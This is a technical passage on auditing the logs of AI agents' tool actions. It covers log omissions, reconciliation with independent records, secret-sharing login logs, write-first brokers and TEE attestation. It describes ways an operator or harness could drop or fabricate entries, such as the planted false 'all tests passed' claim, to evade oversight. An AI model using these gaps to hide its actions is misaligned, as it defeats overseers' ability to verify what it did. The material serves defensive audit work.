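Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the options they compared, only a public blockchain works without the parties agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. This advantage is limited because readers still have to know which blockchain account belongs to the company's recorder, and the company has to announce that separately. If it announced the account only after the employee complained, it could have prepared two logs under two accounts and chosen the more convenient one. A company and an auditor who already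 know each other could instead use witnesses or a timestamping authority, which the researchers accept may be cheaper and simpler.

The Agent Audit Trail keeps a separate chain for each session, and the first entry of a session doesn't refer to any earlier one. The company could therefore delete the whole session of 12 March without breaking any chain. It could also delete the end of a session, which would then look as if it had crashed. Sharif recommends storing a final hash for each session in a separate append-only system. He also recommends that someone other than the agent's operator run the append-only copy of the log, and that the company regularly compare it with the copy it uses for searches. An auditor should treat both recommendations as essential, although the draft requires neither and allows agents with the lowest trust levels to write their own logs.

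All three designs have to deal with sensitive data in a log that nobody may change. The Agent Audit Trail stores only a hash of what the agent sent to a tool. An entry might show that the agent ran a database query at 15:20, but not whether the query concerned payroll. The auditor has to get the original query from another system, and can then use the hash to check that nobody has altered it. A hash doesn't always keep the data secret. If the agent sent only a five-digit employee number, anyone with the hash could hash all 100,000 possibilities and see which one matches.

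The Agent Flight Recorder instead encrypts the full contents of each entry with a separate key, so the company can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

People may also have a legal right to have their data erased. In the Agent Audit Trail, the company replaces the entry with a "tombstone" that records the deletion and keeps the original entry's hash, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. But the chain does not protect what the tombstone says. The company could replace the salary read with a tombstone, cite a data-protection request as the reason, and later change that reason without breaking the chain. The auditor would still see that an entry had been there, and should ask for the deletion request.

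With the Agent Flight Recorder, the company can erase data by destroying keys, which leaves the chain intact. Destroying the key for one entry isn't enough, because the recorder can regenerate it from the key for the whole batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the company has to destroy or replace the batch key. The recorder can also regenerate batch keys from a master secret, so the company has to deal with that secret too before it can tell the employee that the data is gone.

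## Detecting what a log leaves out

Hash chains, checkpoints and witnesses protect only the entries that the harness writes. If the invoice agent reads a salary at 15:20 and the harness never logs the read, the chain still verifies and honest witnesses still sign the checkpoint. The log can establish integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. To show that the agent did not read payroll, the company also needs completeness, meaning that every relevant event has an entry, and the log by itself cannot establish that.

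A log can also lose entries without failing its checks. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may run and adds every decision to a hash chain. In one experiment, Shaw set the database to confirm each write before it reached the disk, then crashed it. Across five runs, the crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, but every chain still verified.

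### Two histories, one log

Zhao proves that if the agent's side writes the log and can leave out an action, no amount of signing can reveal the omission. Suppose the agent reads only purchase orders in March. If it also read one salary and the harness omitted that entry, the log would be the same, including its signatures and any checkpoints that outsiders hold.

An auditor who reads only that log must reach the same verdict in both versions of March. The company's claim is true in the first version and false in the second, so whether the auditor confirms or rejects it, the verdict will be wrong in one of them. An auditor who must never give a wrong verdict therefore can't confirm the claim from this log.

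The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's side can omit the action without changing any record it doesn't control. If the payroll database keeps its own log of reads, the two versions of March leave different records and the argument no longer applies. It also fails if the system blocks any read that has no log entry.
- Independent writers record accurately what passes through them, and the agent's side can't alter their records.
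- The agent's side never records an action it didn't take. Zhao needs this to treat the agent's own entry as proof that an action happened. The impossibility result would hold without it, because a party that can also invent entries has even more ways to make two histories look the same.
- The auditor's rule must never be wrong. Real auditors accept some risk, and Zhao leaves aside the sampling and materiality judgments they make. A harness with a good record in testing gives its log some weight, though not certainty.

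An auditor can refute the company's claim with one authenticated record of a salary read, even if half the other records are missing. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs records that would have shown any such read.

### Omissions in working products

Harnesses leave things out of their logs even when nobody intends to deceive. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in SWE-agent, a widely used open-source coding agent. Its harness accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the whole reply and requests a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Across 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model had sent, with calls missing from 19 runs. The model had sent 21 of the missing calls in parallel, and another 14 contained an argument that the harness rejects. The researchers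 couldn't explain the other two.

Refused calls don't run, so this gap mostly hides attempts, which still matter to an auditor. If the invoice agent tried to open payroll and its harness refused the call for one of these reasons, the record would show only routine work on purchase orders.

Commercial audit logs have had more serious gaps. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can summarize a company's files. Microsoft's customer documentation states that Copilot interactions are logged automatically once auditing is on. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that when he asked Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it, the audit log didn't show that Copilot had accessed the file (*Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Pistachio). He found the problem by chance while testing a product, so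 ordinary users had probably triggered it too.

Korman called the log empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) is more precise: the audit event was there, but its contents were incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage, whether an action appears in the log at all, from fidelity, whether its entry has enough detail to reconstruct what happened. An entry that records a database call without its arguments has good coverage but poor fidelity. Whether the entry was missing or incomplete, an investigator who searched for a payroll file by name would have missed Copilot's access to it. Searching the ordinary file-access events under the user's name wouldn't have helped, because Copilot's reads don't appear there.

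Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August but had no plans to notify customers. He later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. A company that relied on the log during that year may still not know that it was incomplete.

A gap in the record of changes to an agent's settings undermines the claim that the agent *could not* read something. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) describes such a gap in Microsoft's tool for building agents. In late August and September 2025, Copilot Studio failed to log four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, switched off its conversation logging and published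 the new version without any of these changes being logged, then extracted the agent's data as an anonymous user.

The researchers found the gap by making each change themselves, waiting 24 hours and searching the log for it. An auditor can test any log the same way, but a passing result applies only to the day of the test. All four events appeared when Datadog retested in October, but two were missing again in November. Datadog reported in March 2026 that those two were still unreliable, and Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

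### Can a careful reader tell?

*Hearsay* uses coding agents to test whether an auditor can detect an omission in a log by examining the rest of the record. It also tests how well a harness can protect its own log.

Dai and colleagues had a language model read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to look for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The model found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing suitable, and the other three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, one of them with a checksum. A second model, from another vendor, also found none. People checked a sample of the models' other judgments but not this one. The study excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and therefore doesn't cover commercial services that keep records outside the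 framework.

The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, one of the sixteen, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a claim the model had never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

For the reading test, the researchers took 115 genuine records and made a copy of each with one item removed, changed or added. Three language models and a panel of people judged the originals and the copies separately:

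| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Genuine records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught most alterations but also wrongly flagged two in five genuine records as altered. The researchers had refined their alterations until Claude Sonnet 5 could barely distinguish the altered version from the genuine one when shown both side by side, so readers would probably catch clumsier edits more often.

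Omissions were especially hard to spot. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. Both models did much better with the invented sentence, which Claude flagged every time and DeepSeek 11 times out of 14. That sentence described a test run, and a suspicious reader could notice that the record contained no output from it. A missing reply may leave no such clue, so a stronger model won't necessarily do better.

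The three models that read the records still correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from anything other than the agent's own words. An auditor who asks a model to review a log may therefore get a summary that is accurate but too confident.

### What an outside ledger caught

Omissions can be detected by adding a second writer, a component that keeps its own record of the same actions and is outside the control of the agent and its harness. Reconciliation means comparing the two records in both directions. An event that appears only in the second writer's record suggests that the harness's log left it out, while an event that appears only in the harness's log suggests that the entry was made up.

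Dai and colleagues placed their second writer at two points that a harness can't avoid. One part logged every request to the model and every reply, and the other logged every program that started and every file that changed. They then compared this ledger with the harness's record using simple matching rules that required no reader's judgment. The comparison found every omission and every invented sentence in the 28 false aider records.

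The researchers next tried to reproduce an auditor's position by checking one unfamiliar record at a time, without an original for comparison. On 115 altered records in five formats, the checks reported 109 of the alterations. They found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 changes and 38 of 43 inventions. The false-alarm rate is less certain because it depends on the exemptions made for text that harnesses legitimately write but never exchange with the model. The checks wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 genuine records when they used only the exemptions named in advance, and one after the researchers read the records and added more exemptions.

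To avoid this problem in a later test, the researchers fixed all their rules before running three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5. The checks caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or changed entries flagged none of the 84 genuine records. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of those 84, which were SWE-agent records with missing tool calls. To make sure the rules weren't too loose, the researchers also compared genuine records with the ledger from a different task, and the checks flagged every one. When two more harnesses were tested later under the same rules, the checks caught 52 of 56 alterations, and the check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms in 56 records.

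They also gave a language model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new wording failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record succeeded, because the checks tested only whether the ledger contained that text. A revised rule, which in most cases let each ledger entry account for only one record entry, caught all 50 attempts in a second round but also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from one harness.

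A harness can pass false information to the model as well as to the auditor. In 11 runs, the researchers made the harness change a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the false result also entered the ledger's copy of the conversation. The other half of the ledger revealed the change each time, because it contained the operating system's record that the test program had exited with an error.

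These results cover five harnesses on coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and they assume an honest operator. The ledger logged programs starting and files changing, but it logged what a script read from a database only if the script passed the data on to the model. To record all reads of payroll data, the company would need a second log writer closer to that data.

### Matching two logs

Suppose the auditor has the harness's log and the finance system's own access log for March. They can reconcile them as follows:

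1. Export both logs with some extra time at each end of the month, and ask whether either had an outage.
2. Decide what counts as one action, for example one read of one purchase order.
3. Pair entries that carry the same request identifier, and use each entry only once.
4. Compare the details of each pair, including the resource, the action, the result and the caller.
5. List the unpaired entries from each log separately.
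6. Look for each unpaired entry in a third record, such as the broker's log. If nothing explains it, leave it unresolved and name the record that would have settled it.

Here are five invented entries from the morning of 16 March:

| Request | Harness's log | Finance system's log | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-101 | 09:01:10, read order 4471 | 09:01:52, read order 4471 | The entries match, and the clocks differ by 42 seconds |
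| r-102 | 09:02:05 and 09:02:09, read order 4472 | 09:02:51, read order 4472 | The harness probably tried the same request twice |
| r-103 | 09:03:00, read order 4480 | No entry | The request never arrived, the finance log lost it, or the harness invented it |
| r-104 | 09:04:00, ran `match.py` | 09:04:43 to 09:04:45, read 214 orders | The harness recorded the script but not what it read |
| None | No entry | 09:06:12, "accounts-agents" read the salary of employee 88 | The harness omitted a read, or another agent made it |

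The auditor needs to resolve the salary read first, because it could disprove both of the company's claims.

Entries in different logs should be matched by a request identifier, which the broker or the harness's client library should add so that text from the model can't change it. Matching entries by what they describe is much less reliable, because an agent may read the same order three times. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this in simulations that combined three incomplete logs to estimate the true number of actions. With exact identifiers, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number about 95% of the time in both test environments. When Theodoro matched entries by their effects instead, the figure fell to 89% in one environment and 40% in the other. Identifiers also have to be unique to each action. When 5% of the lines in every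 log were duplicates, the figure fell to 9%.

Several ordinary causes can make two honest logs disagree.

A caller may give up on a request that the other system later completes. Shaw sent 155,946 requests to the decision service while crashing, freezing or slowing its components. In 287 cases the service recorded a decision but the client got no answer, and 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second limit at which the service's client library stops waiting. An "allow" decision in the log therefore doesn't show that the tool ran. In a separate test, 65 calls appeared twice, once in the client's record of calls made without a decision and once in the service's log. If each retry carries the original request's identifier, the auditor can group the attempts before counting them.

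The 42-second difference between the clocks in the example is harmless during the morning, but an action near midnight on 31 March could fall in March in one log and April in the other, so the auditor exports a slightly longer period. Shaw's checker paired requests with records only by identifier and used times only to sort the results, for example to find late answers. If the logs share no identifiers, the auditor can estimate the clock difference from distinctive events, but frequent similar reads will remain ambiguous.

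**Shared accounts.** In Zhao's hypothetical example, a signed agent log lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account. The same problem arises with the salary read by "accounts-agents", and a logged token identifier can resolve it.

Records of the same activity can differ because they capture different levels of detail. One script can produce hundreds of reads, as request r-104 does. In one of Theodoro's experiments, an agent carried out 86% of its 1,283 actions through a tool that ran many operations in one call, and the logs recorded only the call. Logs may also shorten long outputs. The auditor should write exemptions for such differences before seeing the records and base them on an entry's position or type. If a rule exempts entries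 that contain a certain phrase, a harness can hide any entry by adding that phrase to it.

### Choosing a second writer

Four components can usually keep a second record of what an agent does:

| Second writer | What it can record | What it misses | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resource, such as the payroll database | Every read made through it, whichever credential the caller used | Copies of the data elsewhere, and who is behind a shared account | Detailed logging of reads, and administrators who can't edit the log |
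| The broker | Every request sent through it, including refused ones, and the agent that sent it | Requests by other routes, and whether an approved action took effect | Closed network routes and correct identification of each agent |
| The operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections made | The contents of encrypted traffic, and events on other machines | An uncompromised system with enough capacity to keep every record |
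| The model provider | Text sent to the model, and the replies and tool calls it returned | Data that a script reads but never sends to the model | How long the provider keeps copies, and whether the harness uses other models |

The payroll database is the best place to start checking the claim that the agent did not read payroll, because it can log a read even if the agent used a forgotten key and bypassed the broker. But many databases don't log ordinary reads by default, so the auditor should check that this logging was on throughout March and recorded which rows or tables each query touched.

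The database can't log reads of the nightly backup in the shared folder. The operating system could record that the agent's process opened the backup file, and the model provider's records could show that salary figures reached the model. A company that keeps records at both the database and the agent can cover more routes to the data than one that keeps two logs at the same point.

If a company runs the database and the broker as well as the harness, a regulator who suspects the company needs a record held by someone else. Dai and colleagues used the model provider's records, which such a company can't change. They retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, and each was identical to the copy in their own ledger.

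That result doesn't yet give a regulator a dependable archive. The researchers fetched the copies within 24 hours, so the test doesn't show what a provider could supply months later. They then tested two harnesses that receive replies in a continuous stream, and the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for one and 234 of 316 for the other. A provider's archive would also contain the full text of every invoice the agent sent to the model, so the company would have to weigh the archive's value as evidence against the privacy risk.

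### When the second log is incomplete too

A second writer can lose records, and one fault can affect several logs at once. Microsoft lost security logs from many of its cloud services in September 2024. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* quotes a review in which Microsoft traced the loss to its internal monitoring agents, ordinary programs that upload log data. An update meant to fix one bug in log collection triggered another, starting at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and periodically restarted the programs or their servers as a temporary workaround, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. Microsoft told customers in a notice, first reported by Business Insider, that the malfunction lasted until 19 September.

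Cybersecurity Dive reported that the loss affected Entra, which manages logins, and the security products Sentinel, Purview and Defender for Cloud. Heimdal Security, a vendor that summarized Microsoft's review, lists Entra's sign-in logs among the potentially incomplete records. Microsoft said that the services themselves kept running and that no security breach was involved.

An auditor who compared an agent's log with Entra's sign-in log for those weeks could have mistaken genuine sign-ins for invented ones because Entra's log lacked them. The auditor could also have missed a sign-in that the agent's log omitted, if Entra's log lacked it too. Comparing Entra's log with another Microsoft log might not have helped if the same fault had affected both. Auditors should therefore check whether two logs share a collection service, as well as whether they have different names and owners.

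An auditor can detect some missing entries if the broker numbers every request consecutively. If the log jumps from 811 to 813, request 812 is missing. The auditor also needs to know the last number issued, because entries missing from the end of the log leave no gap. Requests that never received a number can't be detected this way. In Theodoro's simulations, when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway that numbered them, a method based on gaps in the sequence almost never produced an interval that contained the true total.

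Without reliable numbering, an auditor can sometimes estimate how many actions are missing from every log. Biologists use a similar method, capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from two partial counts. If two logs miss actions independently of each other, then:

actions in neither log ≈ (actions only in log A × actions only in log B) ÷ actions in both

Suppose 40 payments appear in both the broker's log and the finance system's final records, 20 appear only in the log, and 10 appear only in the final records. The estimated number of payments missing from both is 20 × 10 ÷ 40, or 5.

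Theodoro tested this on a working system by replaying recorded agent sessions and repeatedly shutting down the components that delivered two activity logs. The final state of the data, including which files and entries had changed, provided a third record. On average, 6.8% of actions were missing from all three records, and the agent's own log was never complete. The estimate's 95% confidence interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, mostly linked to the test laptop sleeping or running on battery. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, too few to show that the method met its 90% target.

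The method worked only because the final state didn't depend on the components that failed. When Theodoro used the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs. The outages had removed the same actions from both logs, so the overlap made the logs look far more complete than they were.

The method is of limited use for the payroll claim. Theodoro counted only actions that changed data or sent it somewhere. Reading a salary changes nothing, so it leaves no trace in the final state of the database. The auditor might estimate that five payments are missing from the records, but wouldn't learn which five, and couldn't use the same comparison to estimate how many salaries the agent had read.

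## Designs that tie every use of a credential to a log entry

An operator can arrange access so that a credential doesn't work until another party has written a log entry. That party holds something the credential needs, such as half of a key, and helps only after writing the entry. If the invoice agent can't open payroll without that help, a March log with no payroll entries shows that nobody used the agent's credential to open payroll that month. Comparing two logs can reveal a missing entry only after the event, and only if a second writer recorded the event.

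The conclusion holds only if the logging party is honest, no other credential can open payroll, and nobody can reuse the credential without asking the logging party again.

### Splitting a login secret

The best-developed example is Larch (short for "login archive"), which gives users a complete history of their own logins. Dauterman, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Accountable authentication with privacy protection*. They cite the login company Okta, which feared that an intruder at one of its vendors might have reached 366 organizations. Investigators needed three months to establish that the intruder had reached two.

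Larch splits each login secret between the client, meaning the software on the user's device, and a log service that the user chooses. It uses additive secret sharing. Suppose the secret is 5 and all sums are modulo 23, so that counting starts again at 0 after 22. The log service gets a random share, say 20. The client gets the number that adds up to the secret:

8 + 20 = 28, and 28 − 23 = 5

A thief who steals the client's share, 8, learns nothing about the secret, because all 23 values are still possible. The secret would be 0 if the log service's share were 15, 1 if it were 16, and so on. Real shares have nearly 80 digits, which leaves too many possible secrets to guess.

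If the two parties simply added their shares at each login, the client would know the whole secret after the first one. Larch avoids this for FIDO2, the standard behind passkeys and hardware security keys, where the secret is a signing key. The client and the log service each do part of the signature calculation with their own share, and neither sees the other's. One login works like this:

1. The website sends a random challenge. The client hashes it together with the site's name to get the value that needs a signature.
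2. The client encrypts the site's name with a key that only the user has. This becomes the log entry.
3. The client sends the hash and the entry to the log service with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that both contain the same site name without revealing it.
4. The log service checks the proof, stores the entry with the time and the client's network address, and returns its part of the signature.
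5. The client completes the signature and sends it to the website, which sees an ordinary FIDO2 login.

Without the proof, an attacker who had taken over the client could record a visit to a news site while logging in to a bank.

### Logins that Larch misses

If the client was honest when the user set up Larch and created the accounts, an attacker who later takes over the device can't use a Larch credential for the first time without leaving an entry. The log service can't log in by itself or learn which sites the user visits. How much it records after the first login depends on the type of credential:

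| Credential | Time per login | Data exchanged | Computing and network cost of 10 million logins | Logins that can leave no entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO2 key | 150 ms | 1.73 MiB | $19 to $38 | Those made with a backup hardware key |
| One-time code from an authenticator app | 91 ms, after 1.23 seconds of preparation | 65 MiB | $18,086 to $32,588 | Repeat uses of one code, on sites that allow them for about a minute |
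| Password | 74 ms | 3.25 KiB | $2.48 to $4.96 | Every login after the first |

Dauterman and colleagues measured these times with a four-core client and an eight-core log server, for a user with 20 one-time-code accounts and 128 passwords. One-time codes require the two parties to send each other a lot of data because they compute each code jointly, using a general-purpose method.

Passwords are the weakest case because the client needs the password itself to send it to the site. An honest client then deletes it, but an attacker's client can keep it. The log would show that the attacker had obtained the password, but not how often they used it. The researchers argue that after a break-in, users mostly want to know whether an attacker accessed an account at all. The company's claim that its agent did not read payroll also depends on whether any access occurred, since a single read would disprove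 it. But if the user has the same password on several sites, the log may not show which accounts were exposed, because a password obtained with one log entry gives the attacker access to all of them.

Two other gaps lie outside Larch's control. An attacker who steals passwords or one-time-code secrets from the website can log in without contacting the log service. An attacker who has logged in once can often add a new login method to the account, and Larch won't record logins made that way.

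### What would have to change for agents

Larch protects an honest user from a thief, but a regulator may suspect the company itself. The company would be the client, so the regulator couldn't trust it to set up the scheme.

The first change needed is for the payroll database to accept only keys that the log service has confirmed. With FIDO2, the Larch client creates an account's public key and sends it to the website without involving the log service. The website can't tell whether the log service holds a share of the matching private key, so a company could register a key it had made alone. Larch also saves time by letting the client prepare random values for future signatures, which is safe only if the client is honest at that stage. The Larch paper cites signing protocols without this weakness. One takes 226 milliseconds of computation per signature, and a variant takes 2.8 milliseconds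 but sends more data.

Someone other than the company must also be able to read the entries. Only the user can decrypt a Larch log, so a company using Larch could say it had lost the key, and the auditor would see only times, not destinations. If the log service could see the destination, it could compare the entry with the request directly. That would remove the need for the zero-knowledge proof, which accounts for most of the client's computation and nearly all the data exchanged.

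A log of logins is also too coarse for an agent. If the agent logs in once and receives a session that lasts an hour, the log has one entry however many salaries the agent reads. To record each read, the log service would have to co-sign every request. At 150 milliseconds per request, the script that read 214 orders in two seconds would need about 32 seconds if it sent the requests one at a time. The delay would matter little for an agent that waits for a language model between steps, but it might matter for the agent's bulk jobs.

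A static API key has the same weakness as a password, so the company would have to leave it with a broker that logs each use.

Dauterman and colleagues suggest that the log service could also enforce rules on logins. It could refuse to co-sign any request from the invoice agent to payroll. The company would then have evidence that the agent could not read payroll, as well as evidence that it did not.

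### Data that nobody can decrypt unnoticed

A log of credential use doesn't record access to copies of the data, such as a nightly payroll backup in a shared folder. Transparent decryption addresses this by encrypting the data so that nobody can decrypt it without leaving evidence. Cryptographers have proposed it for police access to private messages and for the personal data that vehicles collect.

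The company would encrypt the payroll file and its backups, and divide the decryption key among several trustees. Additive sharing would need all of them every time. Shamir's secret sharing allows a smaller number, for example any two of three. Suppose the secret is again 5, modulo 23. The dealer picks a random line that starts at 5, such as y = 5 + 3x, and gives each trustee one point on it:

- Trustee 1 gets 8.
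- Trustee 2 gets 11.
- Trustee 3 gets 14.

Any two points determine the line and therefore its starting value, but a line through a single point could have any of the 23 starting values.

To read a salary, a program first puts a request in a public or shared log. Each trustee checks that the request is there and applies its share of the decryption key to the encrypted record. The program combines two of these results to get the salary. The trustees never hand over their shares, because anyone with two shares could then decrypt everything without logging a request.

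With this scheme, the agent could copy the backup but learn nothing from it unless the log showed a request. However, the scheme doesn't control what happens to a salary after decryption. If a payroll clerk decrypts the file and saves a readable copy, the agent can open that copy without creating a log entry. The scheme also fails if the company controls two of the three trustees, because it could then decrypt the records without a request.

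### Brokers that write first

A simpler approach leaves the whole credential with one service, which writes the log entry before it acts and does not act if the write fails. This needs no new cryptography, and companies can buy it. But the auditor has to trust the service to log every use before it acts.

HashiCorp's *Audit logging* describes the rule in Vault, a service that stores secrets and issues credentials. Vault sends a record of each request and response to every log destination that the company has enabled. If it can't save the record to at least one of them, it refuses the request. An auditor has several details to check:

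- Auditing is off in a new installation. The refusal rule applies only once someone has enabled a destination, so the auditor needs the history of this setting for March.
- One successful write is enough, so any single destination may lack entries. HashiCorp recommends combining the logs from all of them.
- Vault doesn't log certain administrative requests, including those to unseal it after a restart.
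- By default, Vault replaces most text in the log with a keyed hash. An auditor who knows the name of the payroll credential can ask Vault for the matching hash and search for it. If the company disables a log destination, Vault can no longer compute hashes for that destination's entries, even if the company enables it again.

When a program reads a static key from Vault, the log records that Vault released the key but not what the program did with it. To get an entry for each use, the company needs a broker that keeps the key and makes the request itself.

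Commey (2026) describes such a broker for coding agents in *Names Are Not Objects*. Before the broker carries out a permitted operation, it appends a signed authorization record to a hash chain. Afterwards, it appends a final record with the result. If the first write fails, the operation doesn't run. If the second fails, the broker reports the failure but can't undo the operation. An auditor who finds an authorization without a result should therefore assume the operation may have happened.

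The broker also returns each record's hash and signature to the agent as a receipt. If somebody later cuts off the end of the log, a saved receipt for one of the missing records shows that it was removed. The agent's side has little reason to keep receipts that incriminate it, so the company should send copies elsewhere.

A write-first broker can still lose entries in a crash if it treats them as saved before they reach the disk, as Shaw's database did. Commey made forcing each audit record onto the disk optional and left the option off when measuring performance. A company that relies on the log being complete should turn such an option on and accept slower requests.

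### Permits and closure records

Paired records also appear in two drafts by Christian Munoz of Keel API, a company that makes software for controlling agents. Munoz submitted both to the IETF as an individual in July 2026. They address a gap in the framework by Kasselman and colleagues, which lists what an audit record must contain but doesn't specify its format. Zhao notes that the list includes the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient.

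Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, points out that access tokens and signed requests are short-lived, and that the decision to allow an action leaves no lasting signed record. Munoz's solution is a "permit", which the issuer signs before the action, followed by a "closure record" after it. For the lookup of order 4471, they might contain the following, with invented and shortened hashes:

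| Record | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Decision | Allow |
| Permit | Subject | The invoice agent's SPIFFE identifier |
| Permit | Resource and action | Purchase orders, read |
| Permit | Policy | Invoice rules, version 3 |
| Permit | Hash of the authorized request | 7c1e |
| Closure record | Hash of the request sent | 7c1e |
| Closure record | Hash of the finance system's answer | 40ab |
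| Closure record | Hash of the answer passed to the agent | 40ab |

The auditor checks both signatures and confirms that the two request hashes match. If the hashes differ, the record of what was authorized doesn't match the record of what was sent. The auditor can also use the policy version to see which rules applied that day.

Munoz (2026) acknowledges in *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* that Keel's own software falls short of this. The software copies the second request hash from the first instead of computing it from the bytes it sent. A match between the two hashes therefore shows only that nobody has swapped one of the records. A separate check compares the outgoing request with the permit and blocks the request if they differ, but it leaves no signed record. The software also creates closure records on a best-effort basis and can miss some authorized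 requests without flagging them.

Another weakness of the request hash, which matters for payroll, is that it covers the body of a request but not its address. The draft's example, a call to a language model, has a long body. But a request to read data often has none, so reading order 4471 and reading a salary could produce the same hash. Munoz suggests adding a signature that covers the address, but Keel's software doesn't yet do this.

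Whether a permit is tied to access depends on who sends the request. When Keel's software forwards the request itself, a refusal or an internal error stops the request. The software can also issue only a decision and leave the agent to send the request with its own credential. The agent can then skip the permit altogether, and the closure record may contain only what the agent's side reported. Munoz says the log leaves the completeness gap "relocated, not closed". The auditor has to compare permits with independent records of what ran.

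A resource could close more of the gap by requiring a permit. Munoz describes an access token that carries the permit's identifier, which lets the receiving system fetch and check the permit. If the payroll database refused every token without a valid permit, even an agent with a stolen token couldn't read a salary unless a signed record existed. Keel's software doesn't issue such tokens, and the draft leaves the check optional.

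### When the log fails, access stops

All these designs make the log a point of failure. According to HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices*, if the disk that holds Vault's log fills up, Vault stops answering requests until somebody frees or adds space. The administrator can't fix this by adding a second log destination, because Vault can't process that request either. A closed network connection or an entry too large for the system log can have the same effect. An agent stuck in a loop might fill the disk with records of its own requests and cut off every program that depends on Vault.

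HashiCorp advises companies to enable at least two destinations beforehand. The equivalent with split keys is to use several log services. In Larch, a user can enroll with n log services and require t of them for each login. To see every login later, the user needs the records of n − t + 1 services. With three services and two required, the records of any two services cover every login, because at least one of those two took part in each.

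Suppose each service is unavailable 0.1% of the time and failures are independent. In a 31-day month, an agent that depends on one service would lose about 45 minutes. If it needed all three, it would lose over two hours. If it needed any two of the three, it would lose about eight seconds, though the real figure would probably be higher because a shared cloud provider or a faulty update could take down several services at once.

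Companies may also want an emergency credential that works without the log. Larch users can register a backup hardware key, but anyone who steals that key can log in without creating a log entry. If the invoice company keeps an emergency payroll password, its log no longer covers every way into payroll. The company could keep the password in a sealed envelope with an outside firm that records each opening, and change the password after every use. An auditor would then have to check that firm's records too.

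### Why an auditor might trust the broker's code

A company could run a modified broker that skips the log entry for payroll access, so an auditor who has read the source code still needs evidence that the company was running that code during the audited period. Remote attestation is meant to provide that evidence.

It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE can sign a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted. For a broker, the process could work as follows:

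1. The developers publish the source code and exact build instructions. Anyone can build the program and compute its hash, called a measurement.
2. The company starts the broker in a TEE, and the hardware measures the code as it loads.
3. The auditor sends a fresh random number. The hardware returns a signed report that contains the measurement and the number.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the published one.
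5. The broker creates its log-signing key inside the TEE and includes the key's hash in the report, so the auditor can tell which signatures come from the attested code.

The personnel department can release the payroll credential only to a TEE with the right measurement. A broker that skips log entries would have a different measurement, so it would not receive the credential.

For vendors that won't publish their code, *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running a builder and an auditing program inside TEEs to certify properties of the software without disclosing it to the customer. The customer then has to trust the auditing program to detect a broker that skips log entries.

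Attestation could cover the agent as well. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a monitor checks that an organization's agent runs its approved model, tools and prompt, then records each allowed action in a signed log. But an auditor who knows which agent is running still doesn't know what it will do. A broker is a better subject for attestation because its rules are ordinary code, which an auditor can read to work out whether it ever sends a request before writing the log entry.

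An attestation report covers the code at one moment. It doesn't show that the code is free of bugs, and it covers the broker's list of permitted destinations only if the measurement includes that file. Because the company controls the disk, it could stop the broker, restore an older copy of the log and start the same attested code again, so the auditor still needs checkpoints that someone outside the company holds.

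### Operators with access to the hardware

Attestation is much less convincing when the party under suspicion owns the machine. In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker attaches a device to the connection between the processor and its memory. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the first two were specific to an older generation of Intel's server processors, and TEE.fail extends WireTap to newer generations.

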